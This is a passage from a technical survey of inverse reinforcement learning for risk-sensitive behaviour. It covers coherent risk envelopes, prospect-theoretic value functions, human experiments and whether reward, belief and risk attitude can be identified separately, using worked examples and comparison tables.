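The researcher chooses the directions $a_j$. The constant $b_j$ is the largest value of $a_j^\top v$ over all distributions $v$, so the envelope contains every distribution when all the offsets $r_j$ are zero. Raising an offset moves the corresponding face of the envelope inwards. The authors call the model semi-parametric because it has a fixed list of parameters but does not assume a named risk measure such as CVaR.

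The choice of directions limits which envelopes the method can find. In a driving-simulator study of ten people, the authors used eight faces for four possible manoeuvres, which set a lower and an upper limit on each probability. These limits can represent CVaR exactly, because its envelope consists of the distributions that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. They cannot represent an envelope in which two outcomes must be equally likely. With enough faces in suitable directions, the model can represent any polytope, and the authors suggest taking the directions from the 2017 method.

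The demonstrator in this model chooses from a finite list of control sequences by a Boltzmann policy, with a risk measure in place of the expectation:

$$P(u) \propto \exp(-\beta\, \tilde\tau(u)), \qquad \tilde\tau(u) = \rho_r\Big( C(u) + \operatorname{softmin}_{u'} \tilde\tau(u') \Big).$$

$C(u)$ is the uncertain cost of the current stage, and the softmin is a smooth version of the minimum over the options at the next stage. The learner adjusts the offsets $r$ and the cost weights $c$ together, by gradient steps, to make the observed sequences as probable as possible. To keep the calculation feasible, each sequence covers a whole prepare-and-react period. This means the modelled demonstrator commits to a plan before the disturbance arrives and no longer reacts to it until the next stage.

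The authors acknowledge that this method loses both guarantees of the half-space version. The estimated envelope need not contain the true one, and there is no proof that predictions become correct with more data. The likelihood is also non-convex, so gradient steps may stop at a local optimum. It also has kinks where the gradient does not exist. The authors avoid the kinks with small adjustments, such as moving a face inwards by 0.01 if it does not currently limit the envelope.

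The two methods also treat missing evidence differently. In the likelihood method, the gradient for an offset is zero unless that face affects the worst case in some option under consideration. On the icy road, speeds above 0.5 give no information about the lower limit on the probability of ice, so if the options include only such speeds, the estimate of that limit depends on where the optimisation started. The half-space method would return the interval from 0 to 0.3, which contains the true one. However, the likelihood method handles the distracted driver much better, because it treats one odd trip as improbable, so the trip shifts the estimate without permanently removing part of the envelope.

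### Work since 2025

Several recent papers combine coherent risk with inference from behaviour but choose the risk measure beforehand. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) estimates how heavily an investor weighs risk against expected return. In one version the investor maximises

$$\mu^\top x - \theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(-r^\top x) - c^\top x,$$

where $x$ is the portfolio, $r$ the random returns, $\mu$ their mean and $c$ the transaction costs. The learner estimates $\theta$, with CVaR and its level already fixed. In the language of envelopes, $\theta$ determines how far the investor's envelope stretches from the true probabilities towards that of CVaR. This is a single number, where Singh and colleagues look for a whole shape. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the truth for its main model, which uses variance, if market conditions vary enough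 to identify the parameters. It argues that the same logic carries over to CVaR.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over rewards for each state and action, whereas most methods infer a single number. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns are at least as good as the learner's at every quantile. The learner's policy maximises a risk measure that the researcher sets for the whole run, by default CVaR at 0.05. They explain that they use risk sensitivity mainly to help learn the reward distribution. The method therefore does not estimate how cautious the demonstrator was, and a poor choice of risk measure could distort the inferred rewards.

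The work of Liu and colleagues is closer to the original aim, since they do infer the risk measure. Their distortion riskmetrics depend on a function $h$ that reweights probabilities. For a cost that is never negative,

$$\rho_h(Z) = \int_0^\infty h\big(P(Z \ge z)\big)\, dz.$$

The direct road has a value of $60\,h(0.1)$, because the cost reaches 60 with probability 0.1. With $h(t) = t$ this is the expected cost of 6, and with $h(t) = \min(2t, 1)$ it is 12, the CVaR at level 0.5. Both of these functions are concave and increasing, but $h$ need not be either, so the family also includes measures that are not coherent.

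The learner begins with a finite list of candidate functions and gives them equal probability. It asks the demonstrator to choose between two lotteries, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the next question based on the answers so far. The paper proves that any two candidates that are not multiples of each other rank some pair of lotteries in opposite order, so a finite set of questions can single out the right candidate. Even when the demonstrator sometimes answers inconsistently, the error falls roughly exponentially with the number of questions. The error of an earlier method cited in the paper falls only with the inverse square root of that number, though that method estimates more features of the demonstrator.

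Liu and colleagues criticise previous IRL methods, including that of Majumdar and colleagues, for assuming that people's choices always agree with their risk preferences. The criticism applies to half-space pruning but not to the later likelihood method, which allows for errors. The fast convergence of Liu and colleagues' own method assumes a short list of candidates, which they justify by noting that applications often sort people into a few types, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers.

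Coherent measures can also represent some preferences that distortion riskmetrics cannot. Distortion riskmetrics depend only on the stated probabilities of the costs, so they treat two equally likely events alike. An envelope can treat them differently, for example by allowing a wide range of probabilities for an event the demonstrator knows little about and a narrow range for a familiar one. The questions suit an investor who reads the odds from a table, as in the example of two portfolios, but a driver who has to judge the odds herself may need the more flexible envelope.

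## How are prospect-theoretic value functions fitted to behaviour?

A prospect-theoretic value function has only a few parameters, so a learner can fit it by choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. Ratliff and Mazumdar do this for sequences of decisions, using a valuation rule and a learning algorithm from Shen and colleagues. Their method takes the rewards as given and infers only the demonstrator's attitude to them.

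### What an uncertain outcome is worth

The value function $v$ weights gains by $k_+$ and losses by $k_-$, and the exponents $\zeta_+$ and $\zeta_-$ set its curvature for each. The value of an uncertain outcome $Y$ is the $z$ that solves $\mathbb{E}[v(Y - z)] = v_0$. Because the reference point of $v$ is zero here, outcomes above $z$ count as gains and outcomes below it count as losses.

Take an even gamble on winning or losing 1, with both exponents equal to 1, $k_+ = 1$, $k_- = 2$ and $v_0 = 0$. A win beats the benchmark by $1 - z$ and a loss falls short of it by $1 + z$, so

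$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\,(1 + z) = 0,$$

which gives $z = -1/3$. The agent would pay up to a third of a unit to avoid the gamble. If she instead kept her reference point at zero and averaged $v$, she would get $-1/2$, which is the value of a sure loss of a quarter. The same parameters therefore imply different amounts of caution under the two rules, and estimates made with one rule do not carry over to the other.

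The rules differ more when both outcomes rise by 5. If the reference point stays at zero, 6 and 4 are both gains, and the agent values the gamble at exactly 5. Under Shen and colleagues' rule, the benchmark rises too, so the agent values the gamble at $4\tfrac{2}{3}$ and is as cautious as before.

Ratliff and Mazumdar call the resulting measure a convex risk measure, meaning that diversification never increases risk. The measure is convex in the example, where $v$ is concave, but not for the S-shaped curve that experiments usually find. With a loss exponent below 1, two losses of 2 hurt more than one loss of 4, so an agent can prefer to concentrate losses.

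The gamble also shows how the rule implicitly distorts probabilities. An agent who values the even gamble at $-1/3$ behaves like a risk-neutral agent who thinks she will win with probability one third. Shen and colleagues define a subjective probability in this way. If gains and losses have equal weights and the same exponent $\zeta$, the subjective probability of winning is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{1/\zeta}}{p^{1/\zeta} + (1-p)^{1/\zeta}}.$$

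A 10% chance of winning counts as 25% at $\zeta = 2$ but only about 1% at $\zeta = 0.5$. This fits poorly with prospect-theory experiments, in which people usually overweight small probabilities but have exponents below 1. The same conflict appears in the plots of Shen and colleagues, where the curve that reproduces prospect theory's probability weighting for gains is convex for gains and concave for losses, the reverse of the usual shape.

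### Q-learning with transformed errors

Shen and colleagues chose this valuation rule partly because an agent can learn the values from experience. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action by trial and error. After every step, the agent computes a prediction error, the difference between how well things turned out and what it expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

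Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction $\alpha$ of this error to the old estimate. The risk-sensitive version first passes the error through the value function:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[v(\delta) - v_0].$$

The estimate stops drifting when the average of $v(\delta)$ equals $v_0$. This is the valuation equation again, with the reward plus the value of the next state as the uncertain outcome. The agent doesn't need to know the odds to reach this point. In the even gamble, an estimate that starts at $Q = 0$ rises by $\alpha$ after a win and drops by $2\alpha$ after a loss, so it falls on average. At $Q = -1/3$, a win gives an error of $4/3$ and a loss gives an error of $-2/3$, which $v$ doubles to $-4/3$, so the updates balance.

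Shen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 young adults who played 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round they chose three times how much to invest in a stock, from 0 to 3 euros. Large investments led to better stocks later in the round. The most profitable path returned 90 on average, and the most cautious one lost about 10. Seventeen people mostly took the most profitable path, six mostly took the most cautious one, and seven had no clear preference.

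Three learning models were fitted to each person's choices and compared by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Applying $v$ to the reward alone lowered the score of ordinary Q-learning by 23 points, while applying it to the prediction error instead lowered it by 500. Most people were risk-averse about positive errors and risk-seeking about negative ones.

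The weights $k_+$ and $k_-$ also control how fast the agent learns from good and bad surprises, so these fits would give the same parameters to a person who merely updates more after bad news as to one who dislikes losses.

### Working backwards from choices

Ratliff and Mazumdar's learner assumes that the demonstrator has finished learning and follows a Boltzmann policy with sharpness parameter $\beta$. Suppose the agent from the example can take the even gamble or keep what she has, and $\beta = 4$. She gambles with probability $1/(1 + e^{4/3})$, or about 21% of the time. Given this frequency and the correct $\beta$, the learner can infer that she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. If it wrongly assumes $\beta = 2$, it infers that she weighs them five times as heavily. Ratliff and Mazumdar fix $\beta$ at 4 and the discount factor at 0.95 in their examples, but their method can also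 estimate both.

The learner collects the unknown parameters in a vector $\theta$ and looks for the values that minimise the negative log-likelihood,

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \hat{p}(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\hat{p}(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$. To improve a guess by gradient descent, the learner has to know how the policy changes with $\theta$, and therefore how $Q$ does. There is no formula for $Q$ to differentiate, because $Q$ is itself the solution of an equation. The learner differentiates that equation instead. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the derivative of $Q(s,a)$ with respect to $\theta$, then

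$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta}(\delta) + v'(\delta)\,\big(\gamma\,\phi(s',a^*) - \phi(s,a)\big)\right] = 0,$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the next state. The first term is the direct effect of changing the curve. The second is the indirect effect through the estimates of what this action and the next state are worth.

The gamble has no next state, so the equation is easy to solve by hand. Raising $k_-$ by one unit lowers $v$ after a loss by the size of the shortfall, $2/3$, or by $1/3$ on average. The slope of $v$ is 1 after a win and 2 after a loss, or $3/2$ on average. Therefore $\phi = -(1/3)/(3/2) = -2/9$. Differentiating the explicit solution $z = (k_+ - k_-)/(k_+ + k_-)$ with respect to $k_-$ gives the same value.

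In a larger problem, the learner solves both equations by iteration, first for $Q$ and then for $\phi$. It then updates $\theta$ by gradient descent and repeats the process. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that, for suitable value functions, both iterations converge and the gradient exists for almost every $\theta$. They have no guarantee of finding the best $\theta$, because the likelihood is not convex. In the grid-world tests, they start from five random guesses and keep the best result.

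### Trouble at the reference point

The standard prospect-theoretic curve does not meet the conditions of these proofs. With an exponent of 0.5, its slope for gains is $0.5\,k_+/\sqrt{y}$, which grows without limit as $y$ approaches the reference point, so a tiny prediction error causes a disproportionately large correction. To avoid overshooting, the theory requires a step size no larger than one over the steepest slope, so near the reference point the steps would have to be almost zero. An exponent above 1 causes the opposite problem: the slope falls to zero near the reference point, and small errors hardly change the estimate. The algorithm cannot avoid this region when outcomes are nearly certain, because its prediction errors approach zero as its estimates improve.

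Shen and colleagues had proved convergence only for functions whose slope stays between two positive limits, and they suggested truncating or approximating the others. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift each half of the curve by a small constant $\epsilon$:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+ (y + \epsilon)^{\zeta_+} - k_+ \epsilon^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > 0,\\ -k_- (-y + \epsilon)^{\zeta_-} + k_- \epsilon^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le 0. \end{cases}$$

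The curve still passes through zero, but its slope there is now finite. With an exponent of 0.5, a weight of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the slope at the reference point is 5, and the value of a gain of 1 falls only from 1 to about 0.9. For exponents below 1, the slope still approaches zero far from the reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar avoid this by assuming bounded rewards, which keeps the prediction errors in a range where the slope has a positive minimum.

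Their smoothing limits the slope but leaves a corner at the reference point whenever the slopes on its two sides differ, as they do for an agent with equal exponents and $k_- > k_+$. In practice, learning was much faster with the smoothed version, which also avoided the numerical problems of the original.

### Simulated agents, real prices

Ratliff and Mazumdar first tested the method on a grid world, where an agent moves between squares. Some final squares give a reward of 1 and others give −1. Most other squares give 0.1 and some give −0.1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the seven other directions with probability 0.01, so a path close to a square with a negative reward is risky. Agents with different parameters took five different routes, ranging from one that was risk-seeking about gains to several that stayed progressively farther from losses.

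The error was the total variation distance between the agent's true policy and the fitted one, averaged over all squares. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. An error of 0.01 in a square means that one percentage point of probability would have to move between actions for the policies to match there.

The experiments used three value functions: the original prospect-theoretic function, a smoothed version of it, and an entropic function based on exponential utility. The first test fitted each agent's behaviour with that agent's own type of function, using 1,000 trajectories. The second fitted all three types to 10,000 trajectories from a prospect-theoretic agent with $k_- = 2$, $k_+ = 1$, $\zeta_- = 0.9$ and $\zeta_+ = 0.7$.

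| Fitted function | Error, same type as the agent's (1,000 trajectories) | Error, prospect-theoretic agent (10,000 trajectories) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospect | 0.015 to 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Smoothed prospect | 0.010 to 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Entropic | 0.0003 to 0.002 | 0.054 |

The entropic function did best in the first test, where it had only one parameter to fit. It did worst in the second, with an error of 0.054 compared with 0.015 for the other two functions, probably because it is convex or concave throughout and cannot fit an S-shape. The entropic model still reproduced the agent's most likely route, so matching that route is weak evidence that a model has the right form.

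A further experiment varied the amount of data from zero to 10,000 trajectories, again with an entropic agent and an entropic model. The error fell roughly as $0.04\,x^{-0.54}$, where $x$ is the number of trajectories, so four times as much data roughly halved it. This is close to the theoretical rate of $x^{-1/2}$, at which observed choice frequencies approach the true probabilities. The trend may not hold for the prospect-theoretic curve, whose error with 10,000 trajectories was 0.015, no better than the best cases with 1,000. The comparison is rough because the agents were different, but it suggests that the search for parameters limits the fit more than the amount of data does.

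The second study concerned ride-sharing in Washington, D.C. At each step a passenger either waits or takes a ride at the current price, which is 1, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 times the normal price. Waiting carries a small penalty, and satisfaction with the ride falls over time, but the price may drop. Ratliff and Mazumdar used price records taken every three minutes in November 2016 to estimate how prices change. For example, the highest multiplier was unchanged three minutes later in 55% of cases. They also used the company's data on travel times.

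The experiment used real prices and simulated passengers, whose choices were generated from prospect-theoretic or entropic value functions. The model was then fitted to those choices, with an average error between 0.006 and 0.013 for the prospect-theoretic passengers and about 0.001 for the entropic ones. These results show that the algorithm can reproduce the behaviour of an agent that obeys its assumptions, but not how real passengers respond to surge prices. The paper is also unclear about the simulated passengers. According to a figure caption, the more risk-averse ones take fewer rides, but according to the main text they take more.

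All these tests measure error by comparing policies, not parameters, and different parameters can produce the same policy. For example, with $v_0 = 0$, doubling both weights changes no value of $z$, so behaviour can determine at most their ratio. The authors report that the entropic fits in the first grid-world test recovered the true function, but they give no such comparison for the prospect-theoretic curve, whose four parameters are the ones that describe loss aversion.

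### Adding probability weights

Ratliff and Mazumdar leave out prospect theory's weighting of probabilities, except for the distortion that their valuation rule happens to produce. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, represents it explicitly with a function that raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, such as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

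where $\gamma$ is now a weighting parameter and not the discount factor. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no distortion. The theory applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities. The weight on a gain is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The value of a gamble is then the weighted sum of $v$ over its outcomes, measured from a fixed reference point.

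The driver with two roads shows what probability weighting adds. Suppose her reference point is a free trip and she has the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses, an exponent of 0.88 and a weighting parameter of 0.69. She weights the 10% chance of a crash costing 60 as if it were 17%, which is not enough to make her take the detour. If the crash were ten times rarer and ten times worse, the expected cost would still be 6, but she would weight the 1% chance as about 4% and take the detour. Without the weighting she would take the direct road in both cases, because an exponent below 1 makes her risk-seeking about losses. A model without explicit weighting may therefore misjudge rare disasters.

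*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists expected reward, CVaR and distortion risk measures as special cases of cumulative prospect theory objectives. These objectives are usually not coherent risk measures, because they generally violate translation invariance and subadditivity (*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, 2021).

They are also harder to use over several steps, which is one reason Shen and colleagues gave for preferring their own rule. In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) apply cumulative prospect theory at every step and prove that the values converge if all rewards are at least 1. Computing the gradients also requires an upper limit on the rewards. These conditions rule out losses, so the model cannot represent loss aversion.

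Their setting is a game in which two people cross a room to different doors without colliding. The movements are deterministic, so the only uncertainty is what the other player will do. Each player reasons to a limited depth. A level-1 player expects the other to yield, and a level-2 player expects the other to be at level 1. Probability weighting makes level-1 players more careful, because they underestimate the high probability that the other will yield. It makes level-2 players more aggressive, because for them that probability is low and they overestimate it.

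The learner infers 25 reward weights for each player, the parameter $\gamma$ and the level of reasoning, but not the exponent of $v$, which the authors set at 0.7. Inferring the rewards as well makes the problem harder than Ratliff and Mazumdar's. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the learner identified the two players' reasoning levels correctly in 86% and 92% of cases. The correlation between learned and true rewards averaged 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral maximum-entropy method. The gap cannot be attributed to probability weighting alone, because the risk-neutral method also ignored limited reasoning and treated the other player's path as known in advance.

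Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, also infer rewards and risk parameters together, but from comparisons between pairs of robot actions. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians, and each action leads to a distribution over 50 possible outcomes. A simulated user states which of two actions she prefers. A learner that allowed for cumulative prospect theory chose better actions than one that assumed expected utility when the user followed that theory, but it did worse when she was risk-neutral because its extra parameters made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues leave tests on people to future work.

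### Tests on people

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence that probability weighting helps to predict real choices, in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They compared cumulative prospect theory with a Boltzmann model based on expected reward. In their first study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped both when the chance of a red light was 95% and when it was 5%, even though accelerating had the higher expected reward at 5%. The two models fitted equally well at 95%, but only the prospect-theoretic model could explain the choices at 5%.

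In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, and an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower, although the unstable one was worth 21 points on average. No Boltzmann model based on expected reward could predict this majority preference.

The richer model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models were fitted to the overall shares of people choosing each tower and then tested on those same shares. A model with several free parameters can match a single share in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains, an exponent of 0.88 and a weighting parameter of 0.61, wrongly predict a preference for the unstable tower. They turn a 20% chance into 26%, which makes that tower about 12% more valuable than the stable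 one. Fitting the participants' choices therefore required different parameter values.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a better test of prediction. Seventeen people played two maze games without knowing which of two reward maps applied, one with probability 95% and the other with 5%. When each person's parameters were fitted on one game and used to predict their moves in the other, the prospect-theoretic model did significantly better. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a sure reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25. Fifteen also gave up a higher average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Overweighting a 5% chance explains both choices, while a utility function that is concave everywhere explains only the second.

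Kwon and colleagues also tested the model in the laboratory, where ten people built towers with a robot arm. The participants chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that predicted this finished sooner and moved less than one that predicted they would maximise their points. The robot needed the rewards and probabilities in advance, and every task except the mazes involved a single decision.

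*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) is closer to standard IRL because it starts from recordings of real driving. It combines IRL with nonlinear logistic regression to learn the parameters of cumulative prospect theory. The model predicted drivers' behaviour better than a simple time-to-collision rule and about as well as a neural network that needed much more data.

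More recent work on people has not settled how well these parameters describe behaviour. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people reached for a target while holding a robot's handle. The robot either helped or pushed sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax or make the effort to brace themselves. Five always braced, and the other five braced more often as the probability rose.

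Those five braced in fewer than 10% of trials when the chance of a push was 10%, and most of them braced in more than 90% when it was 90%. Lin and colleagues read this as a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with prospect theory. But the pattern is the opposite of the usual distortion, in which people overweight small probabilities, and it may not involve any distortion. In their model, a person who perceives probabilities accurately, with an effort cost of 1 and a sharpness parameter of 3, would brace 8% of the time at the lowest probability and 92% at the highest.

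The data could not distinguish between such explanations. The model had four free parameters for five probabilities, and the estimates of the two weighting parameters changed considerably with the starting values. An ordinary logistic regression fitted about as well. The model also fixed the values of success and failure at equal magnitude, so it could not measure loss aversion separately.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses a larger sample but simpler choices. To compare people with language models, it fits a four-parameter version of prospect theory to 360 participants' choices between gambles. It treats the participants as one population, and each choice is a one-off decision. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, study sequences of actions, with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking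 on a simulated highway. Dropping the assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% for the pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for the drivers. Their model has no parameter for risk attitude, but the pedestrians also completed a separate test of choice under risk and ambiguity, which could be used to check a risk-sensitive model of the same crossings.

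## Can reward, belief and risk attitude be told apart?

Different combinations of reward, belief and risk attitude can produce the same behaviour, and more observations from the same environment often do not separate them. Outside information sometimes does, such as a task with known rewards or odds that the demonstrator accepts.

### Belief and risk attitude

Suppose Anna believes that the direct road leads to a crash with probability 0.1, and she minimises CVaR at level 0.5. Beth believes the probability is only 0.05 but minimises CVaR at level 0.25, so she is the more cautious of the two. A CVaR envelope contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times its believed probability. For a crash, the limit is

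$$\frac{0.1}{0.5} = \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.2.$$

The same rule gives a limit above 1 for the probability of a safe trip, which excludes nothing, so both envelopes also include a crash probability of 0. Both drivers therefore judge the road by the worst crash probability between 0 and 0.2. For any costs of a crash and a safe trip, they assign the road the same risk and make the same choices.

The same is true of anyone whose believed probability is a fifth of her level $\alpha$, as long as $\alpha$ is at most 5/6. Clara, a risk-neutral driver who believes the crash probability is 0.2, also takes the same roads as Anna and Beth. Her envelope contains only 0.2, but a crash is always the worse outcome on the road, so Anna and Beth choose as if the probability were 0.2 too. A bet that costs 1 and pays 10 after a crash would distinguish her from them. Clara expects to gain 1 and accepts, while Anna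 and Beth refuse because their worst case is now that no crash happens.

Belief is even less determined when the risk measure can be any coherent one. The representation theorem, as Singh and colleagues state it, writes each distribution in the envelope as $q(i) = p(i)\,\zeta(i)$, where $p$ is the belief and $\zeta$ a distortion of it. For any other belief $p'$ that gives every outcome some chance, $q(i)/p'(i)$ is a distortion that leads from $p'$ to the same $q$. The observer therefore cannot tell from the envelope how to divide it into belief and distortion, unless they restrict the risk measure to a narrower family such as CVaR. Singh and colleagues merge the two deliberately because they do not assume that the demonstrator knows the true probabilities.

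The division between belief and risk attitude matters once beliefs change. Suppose a road authority publishes the true crash probability, 0.1, and both Anna and Beth believe it. A crash costs 60, so Anna's risk stays at 12. Beth's worst case is now a crash probability of $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$, and her risk rises to 24. If the detour costs 15, Anna takes the direct road and Beth takes the detour. An observer who knows the true probability can use it to separate belief from risk attitude only if the demonstrator believes it too. An observer who assumed that both drivers had known the true probability all along would have put both at level 0.5 and wrongly predicted that Beth would take the direct road.

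In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulate agents with this kind of false belief. The agents move around a grid where they may slip sideways at each step. Underconfident agents overestimate the chance of slipping and take a long way round squares with negative rewards, while overconfident agents underestimate it and pass close to them. Both maximize the average reward they expect, but an observer who assumed they knew the correct probabilities could mistake the underconfident agents for risk-averse and the overconfident ones for risk-seeking.

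### Reward and utility

Suppose someone must choose between a certain reward of 36 and a coin toss that gives either 100 or nothing. If her utility is the square root of the reward, the certain option has utility 6 and the gamble has expected utility $(10 + 0)/2 = 5$, so she takes the 36 even though the gamble averages 50. A risk-neutral person whose rewards for the same three outcomes are 6 instead of 36, 10 instead of 100, and 0 would make the same choice, and the same choice between any other lotteries over these outcomes. A single decision depends only on the composite $U(r)$, so we cannot infer from it how much of the curvature belongs to $U$ and how much to $r$.

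Rewards that accumulate over several steps can separate them. Suppose the first person has already collected 576 when she gets the same offer. The sure option is now worth $\sqrt{612} \approx 24.7$ to her and the gamble is worth $(\sqrt{676} + \sqrt{576})/2 = 25$, so she gambles. The risk-neutral person still takes the sure option, because past rewards add the same amount to both options.

A person with exponential utility would not make this switch, because her choices do not depend on past rewards, but correlations between steps can reveal her risk attitude. Suppose one coin toss decides two payments. Under the first scheme, heads pays 100 today and another 100 tomorrow, and tails pays nothing. Under the second, heads pays 100 today and tails pays 100 tomorrow. Both schemes give an even chance of 100 each day, so a risk-neutral person who adds up a separate reward for each day is indifferent,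 however she values the payments. Anyone with a strictly concave utility over the total prefers the second scheme, which always pays 100.

All of this requires that the reward for a step does not depend on what the person has already collected. If it did, a risk-neutral person could receive $U(y + r) - U(y)$ at each step, where $y$ is the total so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the final total minus the constant $U(0)$, so she would behave exactly like the utility maximiser. Lazzati and Metelli argue against reusing older IRL models by adding past rewards to the state, partly because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

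Even with that restriction, the units are not determined, because doubling every reward and stretching $U$ to match changes no choice. Lazzati and Metelli fix the units by keeping each step's reward between 0 and 1 and requiring that $U(0) = 0$ and $U(H) = H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. They take the reward as given, which leaves a feasible set of all the utilities under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

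### Scale, units and noise

In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model with $v_0 = 0$, behaviour can determine only the ratio of the weights $k_+$ and $k_-$. Watching the demonstrator learn does not help unless her learning rate is known, because doubling both weights has the same effect on her updates as doubling the rate. A non-zero $v_0$ of unknown size does not help either, because scaling it and the weights by the same factor leaves behaviour unchanged.

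The ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight depends on the units of reward when the exponents for losses and gains differ. One of Ratliff and Mazumdar's simulated agents has a loss weight of 2, a gain weight of 1, and exponents of 0.9 for losses and 0.7 for gains. If those numbers describe rewards in euros, describing the same agent in cents changes the ratio from 2 to $2 \times 100^{0.7 - 0.9} \approx 0.8$, so the agent now appears to weigh losses less heavily than gains. The weights alone therefore don't measure loss aversion, and estimates from two studies are comparable only if the exponents and units are too.

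Coherent risk measures are positively homogeneous, so multiplying every cost by the same positive constant doesn't change how they rank options. If the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy, the scale of the costs can't be identified separately from the noise in the choices. The choice probabilities depend on $\beta\,\rho(Z)$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\rho(Z)$ is the risk of the random cost $Z$, so multiplying every cost by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves them unchanged.

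Fixing the scale does not separate noise from caution. A driver with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ assigns the direct road a risk of 12 and takes the detour, which costs 10, about 88% of the time. A more cautious driver with $\alpha = 0.25$ assigns the direct road a risk of 24, but if she is also much more erratic, with $\beta = 1/7$, she takes the detour equally often. In this case, observing a second pair of roads does distinguish the drivers. If the detour costs 20, the first driver almost never takes it and the second takes it 64% of the time.

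Some comparisons carry no information about costs or risk attitude. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, point out that if every outcome has one of two costs, the agent picks the action least likely to incur the higher cost. For example, a driver choosing among roads that differ only in crash probability always takes the safest one, no matter how much she minds a crash or how cautious she is.

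### What the methods assume and prove

Each method avoids some of these confusions by fixing part of the model in advance.

| Method | What it infers | What it fixes in advance | What is proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, one decision, known costs | Risk envelope, with belief and attitude merged | Costs, dynamics, possible disturbances, no noise | The estimate contains the true envelope; predictions become exact with endless data and strictly convex costs |
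| Singh and colleagues, one decision, unknown costs | Envelope and feature weights | Features, dynamics, possible disturbances, no noise | An outer bound on products of probabilities and weights, but not on the two separately |
| Singh and colleagues, several decisions | Size of the envelope in chosen directions, feature weights | Features, directions, Boltzmann choice, planning horizon | No recovery guarantee |
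| Li | Convex risk function | Losses, reference risk function, no noise | A finite convex program finds a best fit for a broad class of references |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Weights and exponents of $v$; optionally $\beta$ and the discount factor | Rewards, probabilities, reference point, acceptance level; $\beta$ and the discount factor in their tests | The calculations of values and gradients converge, but the fit may be only a local optimum |
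| Tian and colleagues | Reward weights, probability weighting, depth of reasoning | Exponent of $v$, deterministic movement, rewards of at least 1 | Values converge |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Utility over return | Rewards, horizon, no noise; the demonstrator knows the probabilities, which the learner estimates by sampling | With enough data, the estimate makes the observed behaviour nearly optimal |
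| Cheng and colleagues | Costs, risk measure, discount factor | Finite list of candidates, probabilities set by the learner, no noise | Enough random environments single out the right candidate |
| Liu and colleagues | Distortion function | Finite list of candidates, stated lotteries | Error falls roughly exponentially, even with some inconsistent answers |

Singh and colleagues criticise Ratliff and Mazumdar for requiring a known risk measure and a parametric form for the utility, both of which are hard to choose for a new application. Their own method avoids both choices by not separating belief from risk attitude. When the costs are also unknown, the method infers them through product variables, and the theorem about exact predictions no longer applies.

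Cheng and colleagues prove the most about joint inference. For any two different combinations of costs, risk measure and discount factor on their list, there is an environment where the optimal behaviour differs. The proof requires at least three outcomes with different costs, and a limit on how heavily the agent can weight the worst outcomes, which excludes pure worst-case reasoning. They scale every candidate's costs to run from 0 to 1. They also say that Singh and colleagues had already established identifiability for a single decision with known, strictly convex costs. This overstates the earlier theorem, which guarantees recovery of the right actions but not of the right risk envelope.

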